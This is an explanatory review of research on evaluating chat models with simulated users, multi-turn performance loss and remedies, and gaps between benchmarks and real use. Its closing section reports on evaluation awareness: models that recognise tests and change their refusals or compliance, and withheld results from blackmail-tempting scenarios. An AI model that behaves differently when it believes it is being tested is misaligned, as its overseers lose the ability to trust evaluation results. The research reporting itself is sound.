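A chatbot that plays a user tends to keep writing like a chatbot. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) compared simulated messages with the user messages in a public collection of search conversations. The simulated messages averaged 37.5 words and the real ones 12.8. The collection's organisers wrote the real messages, so even these only approximate what customers would type.

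Telling the simulator to write briefly corrected the length of its messages, but they still differed from real ones in other ways. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.88 for the default simulator and stayed around 0.85 or higher with every instruction they tried. When they used a small model trained on real messages as the simulator, the AUC fell to 0.45, about the level of guessing.

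This difference matters when the simulated messages are used as search queries. In the harder of two test sets, the real queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns. In those turns, the default simulator's queries found a relevant passage 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained simulator's. A developer relying on the default simulator would have missed most of the failures. In the easier set, none of the simulators detectably overestimated search performance.

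*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each simulated user received a one-line description of the real user's task. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The simulators based on ordinary chat models averaged between 309 and 2,102, with the highest figure from GPT-5.2 playing a detailed character. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves, expressed more joy and praised the chatbot more often, and most made fewer language errors.

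The study does not measure how well the chatbots did, so its warning about over-optimistic tests is only an inference. Some of the simulated users' extra praise may also have been deserved, because they talked to GPT-4o-mini, while many of the real conversations were with older and weaker models.

Several groups have trained models specifically to play users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B on nearly 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's next message instead of the chatbot's. On coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers also report that better chatbots make worse simulated users.

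More recent results only partly agree. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each of thousands of real and simulated conversations. They then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred. Their measure of the gap is 0 when real and simulated users show each kind of behaviour equally often.

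On coding tasks, the distance between two sets of real users was 0.028. Among the ordinary chat models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came closest to real users, at about 0.25, while Llama-3.1-8B was at 0.42. Strong chatbots can therefore be comparatively good simulators, but larger models are not always better, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B. Every simulator was further from real users on writing tasks than on coding tasks. Most simulators also resembled one another, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is realistic. Combining two simulators that behaved differently brought the mixture closer to real users.

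### Customers and agents

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent uses software tools to change bookings or orders while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every case.

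The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulators gave more information at once and showed less annoyance than people did. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

The researchers combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

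$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+E+100\,(1-\text{ECE})\big].$$

The four $D$ terms compare simulated users with people on style, the amount of information per message, clarification and reactions to errors. $E$ measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rate with simulated users ($s^{\text{sim}}_b$) and with people ($s^{\text{person}}_b$) in each group $b$ of similarly difficult tasks:

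$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b w_b\,\big|s^{\text{sim}}_b-s^{\text{person}}_b\big|,$$

where $w_b$ is the group's share of the tasks.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when groups of people were compared with one another. A simulator with a higher score does not necessarily predict success rates better, because the index averages over several qualities. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 but had the smallest calibration error of the main simulators, 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people.

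UserLM-8B scored 62.0, although its designers had trained it on real messages. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it and the three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. A low success rate can therefore mean that the simulated user made mistakes.

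The people also judged success differently from the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

#### Different simulators and different people

Results on τ-bench also depend on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and found success rates ranging from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

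They then chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They based the levels on how many of five runs with simulated customers the agent had succeeded in, from none at the hardest level to all five at the easiest. With people in the US, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, compared with 0% in simulation. On the tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people.

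The first result is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. Five failures in a row are partly bad luck, so the agent would probably have succeeded in some further simulated runs too. Such bad luck does not easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level has only three tasks.

Because the six levels are evenly spaced, the simulated success rate averages 50%. The agent's average with people in the US was 45.2%, so the simulated rate was slightly too high overall. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore about right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second.

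### When simulated users track human ratings

A simulator can over- or underestimate how well models do and still be useful for comparing them. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or writing a document. The people rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and a language model rated the simulated conversations.

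The researchers compared average ratings in 27 groups per task, one for each combination of a model with a difficulty level or type of document. With a basic simulator, the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the user, with details such as typical message length, style of feedback and preferences for the document. In tutoring, the profile also cut the simulator's average message from about 90 words to 23.5, closer to the human average of 15.5.

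These correlations are high enough for a first comparison of models, and simulation costs less than 3% as much as testing with people. They may be lower for new users, because the profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator was supposed to match. In the writing task, two weak models probably also raised the correlation, since people gave all the others similar ratings.

Averaging also removes differences between people. In 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same model, the two people gave different ratings in 85.3% of pairs, and only one reached the right answer in 35.3%. A single simulated user per task can't represent this variation.

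The medical experiment tested whether simulators could predict which scenarios people would get right with a given model. This is harder than predicting which groups of conversations people would rate highly, which is what Dou and colleagues tested. The two results are therefore compatible, and simulators may be better at identifying a weak chatbot than at predicting how many people a chatbot will help. *AutoSim* can also rank search systems much as human assessors do, but this ability comes from its judgements of the search results, not from realistic user messages.

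### Does simulation understate or exaggerate the problem?

Simulation may understate the problem, because simulated users are easier to deal with than real people. If this makes the model's task easier, scores with real people should be lower, and in several experiments they were. People did worse than simulated patients in the medical scenarios, and GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with human customers than with most of the simulated ones.

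The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from simulators that are given the whole task and have no limit on how much they reveal per message. It does not apply directly to the simulator of Laban and colleagues, which reveals at most one detail per message. The drop from 74.6% to 57.4% with UserLM shows that the choice of simulator matters, but UserLM's own errors could account for part of the drop. Only a test with people attempting the same tasks could show which score is closer to performance with real users.

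Simulated users may instead exaggerate how often models fail, because real users notice mistakes and try to correct them. Some of the medical participants steered the conversation back after the model had misread their symptoms. In *ChatBench*, people using Llama scored 72% on the moral scenarios, compared with 49% for Llama alone. A simulated user that rarely objects doesn't give the model this help, and one that plays its role wrongly causes additional failures. A strict automatic grader can inflate the failure rate further by rejecting outcomes that satisfy the customer.

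But people can only correct errors they recognise. On the moral scenarios, participants working alone had scored higher than Llama, so they had good reason to overrule it. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar symptom usually cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

For simulators that speak freely, the first argument has better support, since most direct comparisons found lower success with people. Simulators that reveal one detail at a time may well exaggerate the loss. On the three sets of maths questions in *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o scored about 18% lower in relative terms than GPT-4o alone. In the sharding experiment, the average relative loss on maths was 31%. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and the *ChatBench* participants could use their own knowledge, so this comparison is only suggestive. In a better test, people would solve the sharded tasks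 themselves, without a finished prompt to copy from.

Testing every model with people would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold.

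## What training and prompting can recover

If a model solves a task when given all the details in one list, but fails when the same details arrive one message at a time, it is able to do the task. It may fail in conversation because it has a habit of answering too early. Developers train chat models largely on single exchanges, and a model that has learned to give a full answer at once will also do so when half the details are missing. Alternatively, the model may lack the separate skill of combining information from several messages. A habit should be easier to correct than a missing skill, with a better prompt or a modest amount of training.

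### Repeating the requirements

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating what the user has said. In a recap, the user adds a last message telling the model its earlier answers were wrong, listing all the details again and asking for another attempt. In a snowball, every message repeats all the details so far and adds a new one. The table shows average scores on the code, database, actions and maths tasks.

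| Model | Original prompt | List in one prompt | One detail per message | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The recap closes about half of the gap between the original prompt and the conversation, and the snowball closes 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

The recap gives the model the same list as the single prompt, so the earlier conversation must be lowering its performance. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of conversations without a recap, and adding one fixed about 43% of these. When given only the list in a new conversation, GPT-4o failed just 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it had also failed in the original conversations, it would have succeeded on $(40.9-9.1)/40.9=78\%$ of the failed conversations by starting again with the list. Zhang and colleagues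 saw a similar limit when they gave a model the correct final requirements but left the earlier conversation in place.

A snowball, in which each message repeats all the earlier details, helps less than a recap, probably because the model still receives and answers an incomplete request at the start. It also makes the user's messages much longer, since a user with five details writes fifteen items instead of five. *MT-OSC* adds that models often answer the old requests again when the user has moved on to a separate question. A recap avoids this, but a system that adds one automatically would have to know which message is the last.

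Handa and Azad found that repeating the clues in a list recovered the whole gap for document search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the query. Other search methods recovered only part of it. This difference makes sense because the repeated list keeps its conversational wording. Repetition can undo a loss caused by spreading the clues over several messages, which was most of the loss for HippoRAG, but it can't undo a loss caused by the wording, which was the main problem for BM25.

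Handa and Azad also tried Plan-on-Graph, in which the language model plans smaller questions and directs the search. It lost only about 2 F1 points in conversation, but it used many more tokens and had the second-lowest scores of all the search methods.

### Warnings, temperature and a fresh start

A warning in the system prompt adds less text than repetition. Laban and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. The average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with larger changes on some tasks. Code improved by about 7 points and actions fell by 6.

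Stricter instructions do not reliably help either. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues told five small models not to calculate an answer to a maths problem until the user had stated every necessary value. This raised the scores of the two largest, OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4, by about 7 points and lowered those of the other three by 5 to 13. They also had GPT-4o-mini decide at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, and all five models did worse. A system like this also needs to recognise when to stop waiting, since wrongly waiting at the last turn leaves the user without an answer.

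Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. For GPT-4o with a complete prompt, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In conversation, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 50. It was still about 30 for both models when Laban and colleagues also set the simulated user's temperature to 0. Replies can vary slightly even at temperature 0, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. And if the most likely response to an incomplete request is a guess, a lower temperature will make the model guess more consistently.

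Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, preferably after combining their requirements. A user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, check the result and paste it into a new chat. This removes the model's wrong answers from its input, whereas a recap in the same conversation leaves them there. Models scored well when given all the requirements in a single list, which supports the advice, but that list was complete and correct. A model's own summary may leave something out or include one of its guesses.

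*MT-OSC* automates part of this work. After every four turns, a language model condenses those turns into one short exchange, using examples of what to keep. The software leaves the most recent turn unchanged and skips condensing when the conversation is both long and repetitive in ways that suggest the details still matter. In the sharded maths conversations, this reduced the average history from 1,260 tokens to 354, while accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.8%.

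Across the ten datasets, the reduction in tokens was statistically significant ($p=0.009$) but the change in scores was not ($p=0.118$). Database accuracy rose by 2.5 points although the history barely shrank, from 105 tokens to 104, so gains of this size may be chance. The evidence that *MT-OSC* saves tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that it closes the gap.

### Whether the model misunderstands the user

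Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute Laban and colleagues' emphasis on unreliability. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable result of training models to be helpful. They attribute the problem instead to people meaning different things by the same words, which the model interprets as an average user would mean them. For example, it may take a short follow-up message as approval of its guess when the user is dissatisfied. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, and that the system needs information about the particular user.

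The two explanations are partly compatible, since unreliability describes how scores vary and a misunderstanding could cause that variation. The main disagreement is about the remedy, as Laban and colleagues want developers to build models that handle conversation reliably by themselves, while Liu and colleagues want a separate component to interpret what the user means.

Their theoretical argument starts by dividing the task in two. If $C$ is the conversation, $I$ what the user wants and $R$ the reply, then

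$$P(R\mid C)\approx\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

The first factor is the chance of giving a particular reply once the intent is clear, and the second is the chance of inferring the right intent. The formula assumes that once the model has inferred the intent, the conversation no longer affects the reply. The recap results count against this assumption, because a model with a complete, explicit list of requirements still did worse when the old conversation was in its input.

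Liu and colleagues then argue that $C$ often does not contain enough information to infer $I$, because users leave things out. This is true of someone who asks for parking near 72nd Street and never names the city. It is not true at the end of a sharded conversation, when the user has supplied every detail. Information about the user's past behaviour, $\mathcal H$, can only remove uncertainty that is still there:

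$$H(I\mid C)-H(I\mid C,\mathcal H)\le H(I\mid C),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. If the conversation already settles what the user wants, the right-hand side is close to zero and the user's history has little to add.

The claim that models fall back on assumptions about an average user has the same limit, since a model needs those assumptions only where the conversation leaves something open. The argument also treats the conversation as fixed, but a model can reduce its uncertainty by asking a question, and the argument doesn't rule out training it to do so.

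Models in the original experiment kept roughly 60% of their full-prompt scores. Liu and colleagues instead give about 60% as the relative loss, and cite the loss being nearly constant as evidence that scale does not help. But the share kept ranged from 50.5% to 66.1% across models and varied much more between tasks. Even a constant loss would not show what caused it, because models trained in similar ways could have learned the same flawed behaviour.

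Their proposed system works well despite these problems. For each kind of task, a language model compares five failed conversations with successful single prompts and writes rules for interpreting the user. A second model, the Mediator, uses the rules to rewrite each new conversation as one complete request, and the assistant receives only this request. Average accuracy on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose from 53.6% to 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.8% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. This closed about 60% of the gap for each model.

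The Mediator probably doesn't succeed by learning individual users' habits, since the simulated users all follow the same instructions. Under one published set of rules, which would suit almost any user, it collects the facts from the user's messages, ignores the assistant's replies and arranges the facts in a logical order. In effect, the Mediator automatically consolidates the requirements and starts a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues recommend. The wording of the rules seems to matter, though, because an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only to 54.7%.

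### Rewards that look beyond the next reply

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can teach models to answer too early. In the usual method, people or models rate single replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. A clarifying question doesn't yet solve the user's problem, so an answer that looks complete tends to get a higher rating, even if it contains guesses.

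*CollabLLM* instead rewards a reply for what happens afterwards. From the history $h_{t-1}$ and the user's message $u_t$, a simulator continues the conversation after each candidate reply $a_t$. If $f$ is such a continuation, $g$ the user's goal and $R^*$ a score for the whole conversation, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(a_t)=\mathbb E_f\big[R^*(h_{t-1},u_t,a_t,f\mid g)\big].$$

$R^*$ gives credit for achieving the goal and for keeping the user engaged, and it subtracts a penalty for length.

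In one example, the user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds steps nobody asked for, such as removing common words, and the final program fails. The *CollabLLM* version first asks about the user's preferences and then writes a correct program. The guess scores higher when only the first reply is rated, but the question scores clearly higher when the reward includes the next two turns.

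With simulated users, task scores were on average 18.5% higher than with the better of two baselines, the original model and one prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. Accuracy on difficult maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the pass rate on programs rose from 11% to 13%.

### Teaching a model from its own single-turn answers

*Found in Conversation* gives the clearest evidence that much of the loss comes from learned behaviour. Its two-stage training method uses the model's good answers to single prompts to improve its answers in conversation.

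In the first, the model learns to wait for missing information. Chen and colleagues split GSM8K maths problems from outside the test set into conversations, and GPT-4o-mini writes the training replies for every turn before the last. Early replies just say that more information is needed. Later ones may ask for a particular detail, but only if the problem requires it and the user has not yet given it. For the last turn, the model is trained on correct answers it wrote when given all the details in one list.

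The second stage uses two copies of the model. The teacher is the original model, which doesn't change, and it reads the list. The student reads the conversation, including the replies it has just written. The teacher writes an answer, and both copies then assign probabilities to each token of that answer. Training changes the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. If $p_k^T$ and $p_k^S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $k$ of an answer with $K$ tokens, the loss is

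$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\text{JS}}(p_k^T,p_k^S),\qquad D_{\text{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where $m=(p+q)/2$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. In words, the loss is the average disagreement between the two copies over the whole answer.

In the house-flipping problem, the final number can be treated as one token. If, for example, the teacher gives a probability of 90% to the correct profit of $70,000 and 10% to the wrong figure of $195,000, while the student gives them 40% and 60%, their disagreement is 0.21 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduces this disagreement by making the student more likely to give the correct figure in conversation.

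The table shows accuracy on the maths test in per cent.

| Model | List in one prompt, before training | Conversation, before | Conversation, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

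The smallest model's accuracy with the list fell from 60.2% to 52.6%, so it closed the gap partly by getting worse on single prompts. The other four lost at most 4.4 points on single prompts. Conversations with most of the models also became up to a third shorter, because the models stopped writing long answers full of guesses.

Learning to wait accounted for less than half of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B reached 55.6% with the first stage alone, and the second stage added another 16 points, partly because models can also wait too long. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had still not attempted an answer in 22.2% of conversations after the user had supplied all the information. Both stages together reduced this to 3.3%. The second stage worked much less well (60.0%) when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection instead of from the model being trained, so the model apparently has to practise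 with its own replies in the history.

The method does not depend on learning from a better model. When Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to teach the smaller Llama-3.2-3B by ordinary distillation, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 30.7%. Replacing the prepared waiting replies with Llama-3.1-8B's own made little difference, and the final accuracy was 70.1%. Since the model had almost no outside help with its answers, it must already have had most of the ability it needed.

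A related method, *MAIGO* (2026), also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. Its teacher receives the user's messages but none of the model's earlier replies, and at the last turn it also receives a complete statement of the requirements.

### Training for other kinds of conversation

Conversations made up of separate questions need different training data. Graf and colleagues built TurnWiseData for this purpose from single requests in WildChat. For each request, GPT-4.1 writes several earlier messages, either rewording it or asking about something related, and the original request comes last. Because the earlier messages do not depend on any replies, the method needs no simulated user.

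The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B to reproduce the replies in 10,000 of these conversations. Its multi-turn replies then beat its own single-turn replies in 42.9% of comparisons, up from 30.1%. But its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.3 to 76.7, and its MMLU score fell from 66.7 to 61.4.

Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, avoided most of this damage. With 20,000 extra conversations, including some that a model wrote by talking to itself, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 44.2%, while IFEval and MMLU scores hardly changed. The training conversations have a similar form to the test conversations, so part of the gain may not extend to other kinds of chat.

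Chen and colleagues, who created Intent-Eval, adapted self-distillation to users who change their minds. In their method, Intent-OPSD, the teacher reads a complete prompt containing the original task if the user rejected a change, or the revised task if the user accepted it. The student reads the whole conversation and writes the final answer, and the loss compares the two models' probabilities for each token of that answer. In *Found in Conversation*, by contrast, the teacher writes the answer.

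Across four models and four kinds of task, average accuracy rose by 10.8 points, from 40.3% to 51.1%. The gain was 21.5 points on the actions task but only about 2 on code. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks reached an average of 47.4%.

Intent-OPSD seems to improve conversation in general more than it teaches a model to ignore rejected changes. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points in plain conversations but by only 7.1 points after a rejected change, so the difference in accuracy between the two settings grew. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with a rejected change even fell, from 37.9% to 23.3%.

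### Frontier models and real users

None of these training experiments includes a frontier model, and the largest model has 26 billion parameters. The results with the Mediator are some evidence that stronger models have the same kind of problem, because GPT-5.2 also did much better when it received the user's requirements as one new request. Some newer models score well on code in conversation, which suggests that developers can remove the problem through training, at least for some tasks. But outsiders cannot tell which part of the training was responsible, and a method that closes the gap on school maths may help less with long projects.

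The gains could also reflect training for a particular kind of simulated user. *Found in Conversation* uses the same splitting procedure to create its training and test conversations, and the user always supplies every detail in the end. Chen and colleagues also tested a less cooperative user, who first gave wrong values and later corrected them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of these problems, compared with 71.0% when the false values were left out. This suggests that the model had not merely learned to expect one correct detail per message, though the test covered only 20 problems.

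*CollabLLM* provides better evidence because Wu and colleagues also tested it with 201 people, who wrote documents with the trained model, the original model, or a model prompted to ask questions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and finished 10.4% faster. They took longest with the model prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones. So training with a simulator helped real people. However, the study measured ratings of documents, not the accuracy of answers, and it required at least eight turns from everyone.

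Training with a simulator that always replies may still make a model ask too often. On a separate set of questions, the *CollabLLM* version asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%.

Suppose a guess would satisfy the user half the time, and an answer after a clarifying question would satisfy them 90% of the time. If the user replies to the question with probability $q$, asking is better only when $0.9q>0.5$, meaning $q$ is above about 56%. Training with a simulated user who always replies sets $q=1$ and so favours asking, but real users may leave instead. Most WildChat conversations end after one turn, but many of those users presumably had what they wanted, so we can't infer from this how many would have answered a question.

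## How turn structure compares with other differences between tests and use

Benchmarks differ from real use in more than the number of turns. Real users ask about different things, write in other languages and styles, and reach the model through products with their own instructions and tools. A developer with a limited budget has to decide which difference to address first.

### Four meanings of importance

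A difference between tests and use can be important in four senses:

- It causes a large loss where it occurs.
- It affects a large share of real use.
- The failures it causes do serious harm.
- It changes which model someone would choose.

The first three combine into one number. If a difference affects a share $p$ of conversations and lowers the score in them by $L$ points, and each lost point does $h$ units of harm, its average cost is

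$$C=p\,L\,h.$$

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for customer service. In 5% of conversations, customers reveal one request over several messages. All customers write less clearly than the people who wrote the benchmark, which lowers both models' scores by 3 points across all conversations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90 | 89 |
| Loss in conversations that spread out a request | 40 | 10 |
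| The same loss averaged over all conversations | 2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from unclear writing, in all conversations | 3 | 3 |
| Average score in use | 85 | 85.5 |

Model A's loss of 40 points in rare conversations lowers its average score less than its loss of 3 points in all conversations. The rare loss does more harm overall only if each point lost in those conversations is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a point lost elsewhere. The rare loss also matters more when choosing between the models. Unclear writing lowers both models' scores equally, so it does not affect the choice, but model A leads on the benchmark while model B does better in use.

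### Different users and different requests

Seegmiller and Preum studied what happens when the users or their requests change. Their method, LENS, uses only the first message and first reply of English conversations in WildChat. They divided these exchanges by date, place and type of user (how early people started using the service and how much they wrote). They then paired different parts of the data for training and testing, which gave 192 shifts between training and test data.

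For each shift, they trained two copies of the same small model. For example, one copy learned from prompts sent from Tokyo and the other from prompts sent from California. Both then answered 100 other prompts from California, and GPT-4o chose the better reply to each. They did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the table shows the average across the three.

| What changed | Shifts | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
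|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same data score 0.96. The published rates for losses, wins and ties do not quite add up to 100%.

Across all the shifts, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons. The 39% loss in the sharding experiment is a fall in scores, so the two figures are not comparable. A model whose replies are always slightly worse loses every comparison, even if its score on tasks with fixed answers hardly changes. A loss rate can also be misleading on its own. In the results for time, the model with older training data lost 44% of comparisons but also won 37%, so its rival won only about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

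The results for user groups and places are surprisingly one-sided. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often. This may be partly because, in the time comparison, the matching model learned from all months up to the test month, so much of its training data came from the same period as the mismatched model's. The researchers also noticed in a sample that heavy users often send variations of one template, so the matching model may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

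LENS also compares training data, rather than tests, with use. A large general model would probably be less affected by such a shift because it has learned from many kinds of users. Because LENS leaves out all later messages, it cannot show whether a change of users matters more than a change from one turn to several.

In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, which gives a more comparable figure, the same agent succeeded about 11 percentage points less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

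### Wording and language

Rewording a task as a list lowered the scores of the models in the original sharding experiment by only about 5%, but it lowered the scores of some small models and document search methods much more. Wording can also have a large effect within a conversation.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) tests this with questions that involve African languages. After the model answers, the user's next message names a particular answer. Models chose that answer 74.7% of the time when the user asserted it, and 67.0% when the user also asked the model to check it. The rate fell to 26.8% when the user asked for a check but presented the answer only as a possibility. All three versions had the same number of turns, so phrasing alone made a difference of up to 48 percentage points. The versions differed in more than style, though, because an assertion also indicates what the user believes.

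Test designers sometimes imitate speakers of other languages by describing them to the model instead of writing prompts in those languages. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the two methods using requests for advice about other people. With the descriptions, models recommended confrontation more often and gave less practical support for changing one's behaviour. These effects had the same direction across three versions of the description but varied in size. The study doesn't establish which advice was better, so the differences don't measure a loss in quality.

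### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score is too high if the model learned the test questions and their answers during training. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and would solve a share $P$ of the others, its score is

$$c+(1-c)P.$$

A model that would normally solve 60% scores 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how easily test data can get into training data. The company first reported that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set. The mistake did not inflate the published scores, which came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used for training.

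Leaked questions could also make the drop from single prompts to conversations look larger than it is. The sharding experiments use well-known public benchmarks, and a memorised answer should help most when the question appears in its original wording. But the models did only slightly worse when they received a reworded list, so memory of the exact wording can explain only a small part of the difference. The list might still trigger a memorised answer, but the conversation should then trigger it too by the end.

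### System prompts and tools

Benchmarks often test a model without the system prompt it has in a product. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares eight models with and without a persona (an assigned role) in conversations that start from real requests. With the persona, all eight followed precise instructions less well, but most gave more expert detail and followed the right procedure more closely. A test without the system prompt could therefore overestimate one quality and underestimate another.

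Handa and Azad tested the same ten models on the same questions with and without document search, so the effect of tools can be compared directly with that of turn structure. The table shows average F1 scores.

| | Full question | Conversation | Loss in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 23.0 | 19.0 | 4.0 |
| With search | 43.6 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| Gain from search | 20.6 | 19.5 | |

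Access to search changed the score about four times as much as receiving the clues over several messages did. A benchmark that leaves out a product's search tool would therefore be much further from the product's real performance than one that leaves out conversation. However, search would probably help much less with writing a short program, a task on which conversation lowered performance more.

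HippoRAG2 was the best search method with full questions and remained so in conversation, although it lost the most points. RAPTOR fell from second place to fourth, but only 0.3 points separated the three methods behind HippoRAG2. Lower in the ranking, BM25 and LightRAG were almost level with full questions (36.5 and 36.3), but LightRAG led by about 4 points in conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

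A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from. The researchers had chosen these questions to bring out that model's ability to tell the difference.

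The models' AUC was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did better than the older ones. The judgements depended partly on style. About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real transcripts came from which model had written the replies, and every model judged Claude's replies to be more like real use.

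This ability matters only if models act on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. In another, by Aranguri and Bloom, reasoning that it was in a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on the safety benchmark FORTRESS.

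The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of safety. If both kinds of reasoning are common, their effects could partly cancel out in an average.

Evaluation awareness may matter most for tests of rare but serious harm. One such test used scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to do things such as commit blackmail. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another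 model's alignment for the same reason.

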